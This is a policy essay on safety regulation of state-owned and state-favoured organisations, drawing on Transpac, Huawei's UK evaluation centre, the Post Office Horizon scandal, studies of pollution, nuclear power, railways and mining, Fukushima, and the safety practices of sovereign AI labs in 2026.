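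Early in 1985 the Minitel accounted for only 6 per cent of Transpac's traffic, but that share understated the load it put on the network. Minitel calls were short and numerous, and a control computer had to set up each one however little data followed. A hundred two-minute Minitel calls needed a hundred set-ups, compared with one for a 200-minute business connection.

In mid-June the control computers could not keep up. Some subscribers lost service for long periods, and service became much slower for everyone else. The worst day was 18 June, according to *Les débuts du réseau public français de commutation de données par paquets* by Guy Pichon, who had taken charge of Transpac's operations in 1982. Within days, the engineers built a separate Minitel network for the Paris region from reused switches, mostly taken from a dismantled European network. They also corrected the software faults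 behind the failures, and had the situation under control in about a fortnight. In late August they tested the network at twice the load that had brought it down.

Transpac had already had trouble with overloads in 1982, when the mechanism that was supposed to let its switches shed excess traffic safely worked badly. Nobody had been able to test the mechanism before accepting the network, because the available equipment could not generate enough traffic. The engineers fixed the switches, and Pichon says they never failed under load again. But in 1985 the fault was in the control computers beside them. Pichon mentions the test at double load only after this second collapse, so Transpac may have strengthened the switches without learning to test the whole network.

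The state contributed to the failure by giving away terminals, which increased demand while the operator was struggling to expand the network, but no minister's deadline caused it. By 1983 some customers were waiting up to 12 months for a connection, and a new generation of switches due in 1984 did not enter service until 1985. A private company with a popular product could have made the same mistake, but its customers might have been able to switch to another supplier.

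Transpac's customers noticed the failure immediately, so the company could not hide it. The detailed explanation is less independent, because it comes mainly from Pichon, who was responsible for the network and described the collapse at a conference in 2004. Schafer adds less flattering figures from the managers of the Minitel service, who found that 34 per cent of calls failed because of congestion, misrouting or busy access points, and 39 per cent failed on the part of the service that sold private companies' content.

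### A foreign champion under inspection

Huawei, founded in Shenzhen in 1987, makes equipment for telephone and data networks. The company says its employees own it. Critics reply that the employees hold their stake through a trade union committee, and that Chinese unions answer to the Communist Party. State financial support is easier to establish. In 2004 the state-owned China Development Bank offered $10 billion in credit to help Huawei expand abroad, mainly by lending to its customers.

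Britain became important to Huawei in 2005, when BT, the former state telephone monopoly, gave it a major contract (TechRadar, *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again*). British officials worried that someone could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt the country's networks. In November 2010, Huawei and the British government opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury.

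The arrangement was unusual because Huawei owned the centre that inspected its products. In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether the company could police itself, and the government set up an oversight board the following year. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to chair it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the other safeguards. The centre's 38 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, the NCSC decided which products mattered to national security, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. In 2018 the staff evaluated 39 products and three larger network designs.

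The inspectors examined products that British operators were already using or had agreed to buy. Their job was to advise the government on the risks, a weaker role than an aviation authority's.

### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* told the government that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced any risks to national security. Two years later, the board's *2017 Annual Report*, covering 2017–18, could give only "limited assurance" because the inspections had exposed new risks.

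The 2019 report was harsher, criticising how Huawei developed software and finding no material progress on the previous year's problems. It warned that future products would be difficult to manage safely until Huawei corrected the underlying defects. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, notes that the board did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

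Attributing known faults to poor engineering doesn't prove that no deliberate fault exists, although Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report confirmed that the company's equipment had no "backdoors", meaning hidden ways in (Huawei (2019)). Badly organised code also makes a deliberate fault harder to find and gives an attacker from any country more accidental weaknesses to use.

One of the board's concerns was "binary equivalence". Programmers write human-readable source code, which a tool converts into the binary program that runs on a machine. Inspectors can rebuild the program from the source code and compare it with the one in use. If the two do not match, the network may be running different code from what the inspectors approved.

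Huawei had promised to improve its software engineering. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) describes a company-wide programme to do so, with an initial budget of $2 billion. The oversight board wanted evidence of better software before it had any confidence in the plan.

The evidence that followed was mixed. Silicon UK's *Oversight Board Again Flags Huawei Security Concerns* quotes the board's 2020 report, which found that Huawei had significantly improved how it built certain products used in Britain. The board could not tell whether the improvement extended beyond those products. According to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*, the same report described a security flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use.

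In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board credited Huawei with sustained progress on individual issues, including binary equivalence and circuit boards with an outdated component. But it found "no overall improvement" in 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected. Huawei quoted the board's praise when Capacity asked it to comment for *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*.

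In July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave them until 2027 to remove what they had. The United States had just restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and the NCSC advised that it could not vouch for products built with replacement chips, so the board's published criticism was not the only reason for the decision.

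The centre kept working, but in 2020 uncertainty about a new telecommunications law led to a contractual problem that limited which products the NCSC could choose for inspection. The board objected that no contract should constrain that choice. It published the objection in a report that all its members, including the Huawei executive, had agreed.

Few champions have had outsiders publish reports on the quality of their engineering year after year. The British government could be frank partly because it did not sponsor Huawei and lost little political credit when the company did badly. The reports are strong evidence that Huawei's engineering was poor, but weaker evidence that state support was the cause, because the board did not examine Huawei's relations with the Chinese government or inspect its competitors in the same way.

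### Britain's own computer champion

International Computers Limited (ICL) was formed in 1968, when the British government encouraged the country's main computer makers to merge into a national champion that could compete with IBM. The government bought about a tenth of ICL's shares and gave it £13.5 million for research. For years, public bodies favoured ICL when buying large computers. When the company nearly failed in 1981, the government guaranteed £200 million of its loans. Japan's Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL in 1990 and later the rest.

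In 1996 the Benefits Agency and the state-owned Post Office chose an ICL subsidiary, Pathway, to computerise post offices and replace paper benefit books with a payment card. The National Audit Office later reported that Pathway had come last of three bidders on eight of eleven technical and management criteria. It won because its bid was the cheapest and left the government with less of the financial risk, so the choice can be explained without favouritism towards ICL.

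By 1998 the project, called Horizon, was badly late, and the Department of Social Security wanted to stop it. Pathway engineers investigating faults in the software that recorded counter transactions found poor code and recommended considering a rewrite. By 2000, Pathway's managers had decided to keep repairing the old code. Ministers did not have the engineers' internal report when they made their decision about Horizon. An independent panel had told them in July 1998 that the project was technically viable.

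In December 1998 Geoff Mulgan, an adviser to Prime Minister Tony Blair, warned that continuing with Horizon could leave the government with an expensive, inflexible and possibly unreliable system. Blair wrote on the papers that he would favour continuing if Mulgan had not called the system flawed, and asked for a clear view. Peter Mandelson, the trade secretary, argued for going ahead, relying on the experts who had judged Horizon sound.

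Blair's office also received warnings that cancellation would put at risk jobs and relations with Japan, whose companies were major investors in Britain. The British ambassador in Tokyo passed on one from Fujitsu's vice-chairman, who said cancellation would have serious consequences for ICL.

In May 1999 the government dropped the benefit card but kept the Horizon system for post offices. This was not simply a rescue of ICL, which wrote off £180 million. Thousands of branches still needed computers and a new contract would have taken years, so ministers also had reasons to continue that were unrelated to Fujitsu. The surviving papers show that concern for ICL and Japan was a reason to continue, but they do not show that ministers would have cancelled Horizon without it.

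### How a computer error became a crime

Most British post offices are small businesses run by subpostmasters under contract to the Post Office. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally demanded payment without proving either.

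An incident in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, shows how a fault could create a debt:

1. A subpostmaster recorded the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a mobile branch.
2. The screen froze, so the subpostmaster pressed the key again.
3. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, a total of £32,000.
4. Only £8,000 existed, so the accounts showed £24,000 missing.

Fujitsu found that a fault that could duplicate transfers had affected dozens of branches over five years. An earlier fault, named after a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk, could also duplicate transfers and lasted from about 2000 to 2006.

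Even rare errors are dangerous in a system as large as Horizon. If Horizon had produced the correct balance 99.99 per cent of the time, with 18,000 branches each closing their accounts monthly, about 22 sets of accounts a year would still have been wrong. Investigators looked into branches with shortfalls, so wrong accounts would have been far more common among the subpostmasters they accused than among subpostmasters in general.

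The Post Office had its own investigators and brought its own prosecutions. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and some had signed accounts they knew were wrong because they could not otherwise open the branch the next day.

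### What the Post Office and Fujitsu kept to themselves

Subpostmasters reported problems, but many remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else had any. Each therefore knew only about their own unexplained shortfall, while the Post Office and Fujitsu could see the pattern. James Reason's idea of a reporting culture requires both a way to report problems and someone who compares the reports and is willing to believe them.

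In 2010 Fujitsu found a fault in a new version of Horizon that left the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance. Notes of a meeting with the Post Office record a warning that telling the branches could affect court cases in which people were challenging Horizon's data. A Fujitsu report on the fault reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers days before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, that October. Her defence did not receive it, and she went to prison while pregnant. The fault probably did not cause her shortfall, which arose under the older version, but the jury never heard that Fujitsu had found such an error that year.

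The Post Office also denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose known faults. The Post Office then largely stopped prosecuting over Horizon, but most people already convicted did not learn why until 2020. In 2015 it ended its contract with Second Sight, the outside accountants it had hired to investigate complaints.

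The faults became fully public because 555 people sued. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024. In January 2024 Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's head in Europe, told MPs that Fujitsu and the Post Office had known about errors in Horizon since its earliest days.

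The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It covered the harm to victims and their compensation, leaving a full account of responsibility to later volumes. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and many others lost their homes, their health or their standing in their villages. Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, but that the organisation maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate".

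Secrecy explains more of this harm than the 1999 decision to buy Horizon does. A government that knew Horizon might be unreliable could have bought it and still protected people by making the Post Office share its list of faults and prove each debt. The subpostmasters' contract and the prosecutions turned accounting errors into bankruptcies and prison sentences, and secrecy kept the victims from defending themselves. The state contributed more clearly as the Post Office's owner than as ICL's former sponsor. Ministers often treated Horizon as an operational matter for the Post Office, which left the organisation with the most to lose from admitting the faults to answer questions about them.

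## Do governments police their own organisations less strictly?

Well-known cases give only limited evidence that governments are more lenient with organisations they own or favour. The Post Office prosecuted its own subpostmasters, and the Air Ministry certified the R101, an airship it had built itself, but people remember these cases because they ended badly. There is also seldom a similar private project to compare them with. Even the R101 and the privately built R100, which were meant for the same job, had different engines and routes.

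Studying only failures can make a common practice look like a cause. Suppose ministers set political deadlines for 80 of 100 state-backed projects, and people die in five of the 100. Even if deadlines have no effect on safety, a historian who studies only those five should expect to find a political deadline in four of them. To learn whether deadlines affect safety, the historian also needs to compare those five with the other 95.

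A single accident proves little about how ownership affects safety. In *Can Nuclear Power Compete*, Rothwell (1992) names two accidents that slowed the licensing of American reactors, the fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The federal government's Tennessee Valley Authority owned Browns Ferry, while private companies owned Three Mile Island.

Several researchers have avoided this problem by comparing many organisations. Disasters are too rare for such comparisons, so the researchers mostly count rule violations and smaller accidents.

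### Who breaks pollution rules, and who pays

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws. The study covered power plants, hospitals and water utilities because public and private owners do much the same work in each. The regulators were the federal Environmental Protection Agency and its state counterparts.

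| | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities serving at least 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Clean Air Act | Safe Drinking Water Act |
| Years | 2000 to 2011 | 2010 to 2013 |
| Facilities | 3,102 plants and 1,009 hospitals | 4,277 |
| Publicly owned | 11 per cent of plants, 18 per cent of hospitals | 89 per cent |
| Extra violations at public facilities | 9 per cent for all breaches, 20 per cent for serious ones | 14 per cent for health rules, 29 per cent for monitoring rules |

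These gaps remained after the researchers allowed for differences such as a facility's size, its past violations, and local poverty and unemployment. The gaps were small in absolute terms. Public ownership raised a power plant's or hospital's chance of being in breach in a given year by about one percentage point. It added about 0.02 health violations a year at a water utility, or one every fifty years.

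Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to what each side expects. A private company can usually raise its prices to pay for new equipment, but the manager of a town's waterworks may have to persuade elected councillors to increase bills. If the regulator fines the town, it can appeal to friendly legislators as well as to the courts, and earlier research suggests that public bodies win such appeals more often than companies do. The town also has no competitor that could take its customers.

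Suppose a filter costs $1 million and the fine for not having one is $1.5 million. A company that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of paying the fine expects to lose $1.2 million without the filter, so it buys one. If the town's managers think their chance of paying is 50 per cent, they expect to lose only $750,000, so they don't buy one.

The regulator can foresee this too. A fine on a public body takes money from the people the law is supposed to protect, and a successful appeal wastes the regulator's effort. The regulator can rarely close the organisation. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically shut down the US Navy. After the Tennessee Valley Authority lost a series of legal battles over its Tellico Dam, it obtained an exemption through Congress.

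The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public bodies is weaker than the evidence that public bodies break more rules. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20 per cent less likely than private ones to be fined, but almost as likely to receive some kind of sanction. Regulators were about 3 per cent less likely to take formal action against public water utilities than against private ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

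The higher violation rate is also uncertain outside the industries the study focused on. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public hospitals and utilities may also serve patients or places that private companies avoid, and county statistics on income and poverty may not fully capture this. But a lenient regulator might fail to record some public violations, which would make the true gap larger.

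*Regulating Government*, an earlier review of American data by Davies and Probst, also found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act. Public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities seriously breaching the Act, though Davies and Probst warned that poor data made the two sectors hard to compare.

A municipal waterworks differs from a technology champion because it has little national prestige to protect and its customers cannot switch supplier. Konisky and Teodoro's explanation therefore fits the Post Office, which the country could not do without, better than Airbus, whose customers could buy from Boeing. Konisky said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatisation was not the only possible remedy, and that governments could also give public bodies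 stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### Reactors that changed hands

Researchers can compare American nuclear plants before and after a change of owner. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and that utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers.

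Most of the sellers were already private companies, but state commissions had set their prices to cover their costs. Because the sellers could pass their costs on to captive customers, they had something close to a soft budget constraint. The sales are therefore evidence about protection from the market, not state ownership.

Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at plants that had new owners with the change at the rest. For example, if unsafe events fell from ten to six a year at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the others, this method would attribute two of the four fewer events to the sale and the other two to whatever was improving safety everywhere.

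The sold plants did at least as well on safety as the others. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events" (faults that cause an unplanned change in power). The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced about 10 per cent more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

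Hausman's explanation is that an owner selling power at market prices loses a lot of money whenever a reactor stops, and so has a reason to maintain it well. This incentive works only if a regulator is willing to shut down an unsafe plant. It might also fail at a plant that is about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect. Another possible explanation is experience, since the three largest companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity.

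Lei and Tsai (2019) disputed the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to these criticisms.

Neither analysis suggests that exposure to the market made the plants more dangerous. But both rely on minor events, which may be a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown.

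### British trains after privatisation

From April 1994 the British government divided the state-owned British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Many people feared that safety would suffer because of the profit motive, inexperienced operators and confusion over who was responsible for what.

Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, used accident records going back to 1967 to extend British Rail's downward trend in accidents to 2003, then checked whether the privatised railway had more accidents than that trend predicted. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1994 would have favoured the private companies, because safety had already been improving for decades under British Rail. OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) gives the results.

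| Type of accident after privatisation | Expected | Actual | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | 319 | 209 | Yes |
| Fatal train collisions and derailments | 10.8 | 9 | No |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | No |
| Other significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | 1,146 | 915 | Yes |

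Train collisions and derailments killed 59 people, when about 40 deaths were expected. The 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 of them. A single severe crash is weak evidence about a whole railway, but this one strongly influenced how the public judged privatisation.

Japan privatised its national railway in 1987. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports 331 train accidents there from then until 2006, compared with the 452 expected from the earlier trend. Evans considers the figures strong evidence against the view that privatisation made safety worse, but does not claim that it improved safety in Japan or Britain.

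British Rail reduced its rate of fatal collisions and derailments by about 5 per cent a year, or roughly three-quarters over 27 years, so the figures don't suggest that the state was a careless owner. The method assumes that this progress would have continued at the same pace. Governments that restructured their railways also generally spent more on safety regulation, so the results are for private operators under closer supervision.

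Private ownership did not guarantee safety when money was short. In the 1960s, America's private railways had serious financial problems and cut investment in their track while heavier freight cars were coming into use. Derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply. Safety improved after Congress let the railways set their own prices and gave the federal safety regulator stronger powers, so either change might explain the improvement.

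The evidence from other industries is thin. In a 2007 review described in the OECD report, Egan and colleagues searched more than 13,000 titles for studies of how privatisation had affected health and safety in developed countries since 1945, and found only 11 they could use. They concluded that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void". They found no robust evidence that privatisation had increased injuries to workers or customers, although the best study linked it to more stress-related illness where companies also cut jobs.

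### Where state mines were safer

The strongest evidence in favour of state ownership comes from Chinese coal. In the 1980s the government encouraged almost anyone to open a mine, and by 1991 there were more than 100,000 small local mines. Wang, in *Regulating Death at Coalmines*, calculates that their death rate per tonne was almost ten times that of state mines. During the 1990s, 4,000 to 5,000 people a year died in the small mines, about three-quarters of all deaths in the industry. The real number was probably higher, because mine owners often hid deaths with the help of local officials.

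Ownership explains only part of this gap. Large mines can spread the cost of ventilation and gas monitors over more coal. Most workers in the small mines were farmers with little training, and owners who feared that the government would soon close their mine had little reason to invest in it. Measuring deaths per tonne also favours state mines if they use more machinery. If a small mine needs five times as many miners to produce a tonne, a tenfold difference in deaths per tonne is only a twofold difference in deaths per miner.

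Townships and villages owned some of the small mines, and county and township governments were supposed to regulate them all. Many of these governments depended on the mines for jobs and for the taxes that paid their officials' salaries, so they overlooked violations. A government can therefore have a reason to be lenient even when it does not own the business.

The state mines support the idea that a soft budget constraint can protect people. In the early 1980s the government paid directly for much of the mines' safety equipment, and their annual deaths fell from 4,153 in 1979 to 1,994 in 1990. The government ended this funding after 1988 and made the mines compete. Between 1996 and 2000 the mines spent less than half of what they were supposed to on preventing disasters such as gas explosions. Deaths mostly stopped falling in the 1990s, but untrained workers on short contracts were also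 replacing many experienced miners at the time.

State ownership protected miners much less when the government demanded more coal. In the first eight years of the People's Republic, about 700 people a year died in state mines. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth, coal production doubled in a year, and deaths rose to 5,098 in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960. Wang thinks deaths probably rose because local governments rushed to open new mines without much concern for safety.

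Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concludes that Chinese coal mining has become far safer since 2003 and that false reporting could not explain the improvement. Economic growth and changes in the labour market helped, but Wright considers the state's commitment and policies central to the speed and scale of the improvement. Together with Wang's figures, this suggests that the same state can regulate an industry badly or well, depending on what it wants from that industry.

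### When the promoter is also the regulator

A government can create a conflict of interest, even in an industry it doesn't own, by making one body responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe. In Europe, EASA certifies Airbus aircraft but does not lend to the company. Some governments now both fund their AI industries and run AI safety institutes. Nuclear power has the longest record of this conflict.

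In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build reactors and left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both promote and regulate them. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes a close alliance between the AEC, the electricity companies and the congressional committee that oversaw them. All three had little reason to slow the growth of nuclear power because they benefited from it.

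Outsiders began to break up this alliance around 1970. In 1971 a court ruled that the AEC must study the environmental effects of reactors itself instead of relying on companies' reports. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social and commercial battles". In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core in an accident. The hearings lasted about 18 months, and critics alleged that the AEC had suppressed information and intimidated dissenting staff.

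The hearings damaged the AEC's credibility and helped persuade Congress to abolish it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created one agency to develop nuclear power and another to regulate its safety, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975.

Benson found evidence that closer scrutiny made reactors safer. Reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later reported fewer minor safety incidents, even after Benson allowed for their age and technical design. A 1 per cent longer wait was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer incidents, which implies about 24 per cent fewer if the wait doubled. Benson warns that this does not prove that the longer reviews caused the difference.

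Splitting the AEC in 1975 may not be what made reactor licensing stricter, because reviews were already getting longer. Reactors that received operating licences before the 1971 ruling had waited 21 months on average, while those under review when it was issued waited 46. Courts and public opponents had therefore made licensing more demanding while the AEC was still both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

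Cohen (1979), an earlier study that Benson discusses, helps to explain how. It found that hearings on construction permits took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned a plant's ability to prevent or contain accidents, though Cohen attributed the delays mainly to the regulator's uncertainty about whether reactors were safe. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 objections to the substance of an application, but opponents may still have made the staff examine the objections that failed.

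Splitting up the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not immediately change the regulator's habits. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited many AEC staff, retained some of the AEC's attitude of promoting nuclear power.

### Fukushima's private operator

Japan kept the regulation and promotion of nuclear power together for much longer. In 2001 it set up a nuclear safety agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. This ministry was the successor to the one that had funded the Fifth Generation project. Japan had already joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires an effective separation between the two jobs.

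On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut the power to its reactors' cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, with the power to demand documents. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

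The commission found that TEPCO and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all its power. The agency knew TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave the company no specific instructions. It had also learned of measures the United States introduced after the 11 September 2001 attacks for coping with a total loss of power, but had not told Japanese operators to adopt them.

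The Fukushima disaster is evidence about state sponsorship rather than state ownership, because TEPCO was a private company until the state took control of it in 2012. The government had supported nuclear power for decades, through payments to towns that accepted reactors and electricity prices that let companies recover their costs.

TEPCO also had commercial reasons for delay. According to the commission, it feared that stricter rules would force it to shut down reactors and help opponents who were suing it. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at a site where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more study instead of building defences, and TEPCO did not give the safety agency the figure until four days before the disaster.

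A weak regulator did not make the Fukushima accident inevitable. The Onagawa power station also belonged to a private company and had the same regulator. It was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but its builders had put it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely.

In September 2012 Japan moved nuclear safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. Its commissioners need parliament's approval, and the law restricts its staff from returning to jobs in bodies that promote nuclear power. The authority can also make old reactors meet new standards, whereas its predecessor had mostly left this to the companies.

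In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the first time it had refused a restart. The government wanted more nuclear power at the time, so the refusal is good evidence that the authority could resist pressure. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether the reform has made them less likely.

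## How do sovereign AI labs handle safety, deadlines and disclosure today?

A sovereign AI lab is a developer that a government funds, owns or favours so that the country does not depend on foreign models. Most of these labs or their state programmes are a few years old and lack the long accident records that reactors and railways have. The evidence on how they handle safety comes from their schedules, their published documents and what outsiders can check.

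### How close they are to the frontier

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts a project only if a government ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and invests substantial public money in computing, models or data. The index contained one project in January 2023. By mid-2026 it had 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

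Most of these projects build data centres and other infrastructure. About 63 produce a model. The cheapest way to do so is to further train a foreign model with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, on local data. Of the 25 projects that name the model they started from, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta.

CNAS counts 21 projects that train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. That is a third of the 63 projects, although the think tank's August commentary puts the share at about 40 per cent.

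CNAS reports that all of the models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. These models can still be useful. The canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's national model, Apertus, which now translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's models.

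A national model that lags behind freely available ones adds little risk of misuse, because criminals can download a better model. Its mistakes can still harm people. The Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software, and its errors ruined people because the institution trusted it. Further training of a foreign model can also weaken the original developer's safeguards, so the new developer has to repeat the safety tests.

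### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model related to Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the US Commerce Department soon used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and reports that it covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

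A foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for almost three weeks because of an order from Washington. The order gave other countries a reason to want local developers and also open weights, since no one can withdraw a model once a government has copied its weights onto its own computers.

The French developer Mistral released its Large 4 model in October and aimed it at businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). CNAS thinks the same fear is leading more countries to train their own models, and advises Washington to make access more predictable.

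The June order probably strengthened demand that already existed, but this is harder to show. CNAS counted 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, which ended 18 days after the order. Governments also had worries that predated the order. Chatham House describes growing concern about a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data American companies store abroad, and notes that South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025.

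A national model does not remove the dependence either. Nvidia, an American company, supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and the US government can restrict chip exports too.

### Six developers compared

The table covers five developers and one planned lab. A point marked "unconfirmed" has not been established, but the developer may well have published the relevant document.

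| Developer | Who pays | Sponsor's dates | Safety framework and test results | Outside inspection | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France), Large 4 | Private investors and France's state investment bank | None known | No full framework published by June 2026; results for Large 4 unconfirmed | Anyone, after release | Open |
| LG AI Research (South Korea), K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG, with state-funded chips | Elimination rounds, planned every six months | Framework unconfirmed; company's scores on two safety benchmarks | Contest judges | First version open; 2.0 unconfirmed |
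| SK Telecom (South Korea), A.X K2 | SK Telecom, with state grants and chips | The same rounds | Both unconfirmed | Contest judges | A.X K1 open; K2 unconfirmed |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Abu Dhabi state investors and Microsoft, among others | Unconfirmed | Framework published in February 2025; latest results unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Open for its Jais models |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Public universities and the national supercomputing centre | None known | Both unconfirmed | Anyone, including its training data and code | Open |
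| European Frontier AI Initiative | France, Germany and the European Commission, with other partners | Launch planned for early 2026; outcome unconfirmed | No model yet known | Undecided when announced | Undecided when announced |

Mistral is a private company that the French state supports more by favouring it than by owning it. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Apertus is closer to a public research project, while the South Korean teams are companies competing for state help.

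Sarvam is an Indian company supported by the national AI programme. CNAS reports that an AI summit in Delhi showcased its models in February 2026. There is no evidence that the summit made Sarvam hurry, although summits can have a similar effect to the public displays that interrupted the R101's trials.

The planned European lab is meant to be a public-private non-profit. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, argued that this structure would protect researchers from the commercial pressure to "release or perish". It also called for strong security and a mission centred on models that people can understand and control. A recruitment page from SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, offers anyone who wants to found a frontier lab "€1 billion– and full permission to build".

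### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea is the clearest example of a sponsor setting dates for AI developers. In June 2025, its science ministry launched a contest to build a national model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. That August, the ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate one every six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*.

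The first round removed two teams. Digital Today reports that the ministry judged that the model from one of them, Naver Cloud, was not independent enough. The ministry then invited applications for an extra place, and the start-up Motif Technologies joined.

In August 2026 the ministry cut the four teams to three. A Korean report of the ministry's briefing, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026), gives the scoring.

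| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert judges | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The published scoring had no separate item for safety. The experts may have considered it, and a state agency's tests, worth 15 of the 40 benchmark points, may have covered it. But the scoring gave teams little reason to spend an extra month looking for dangerous behaviour instead of making their models more capable or easier to use.

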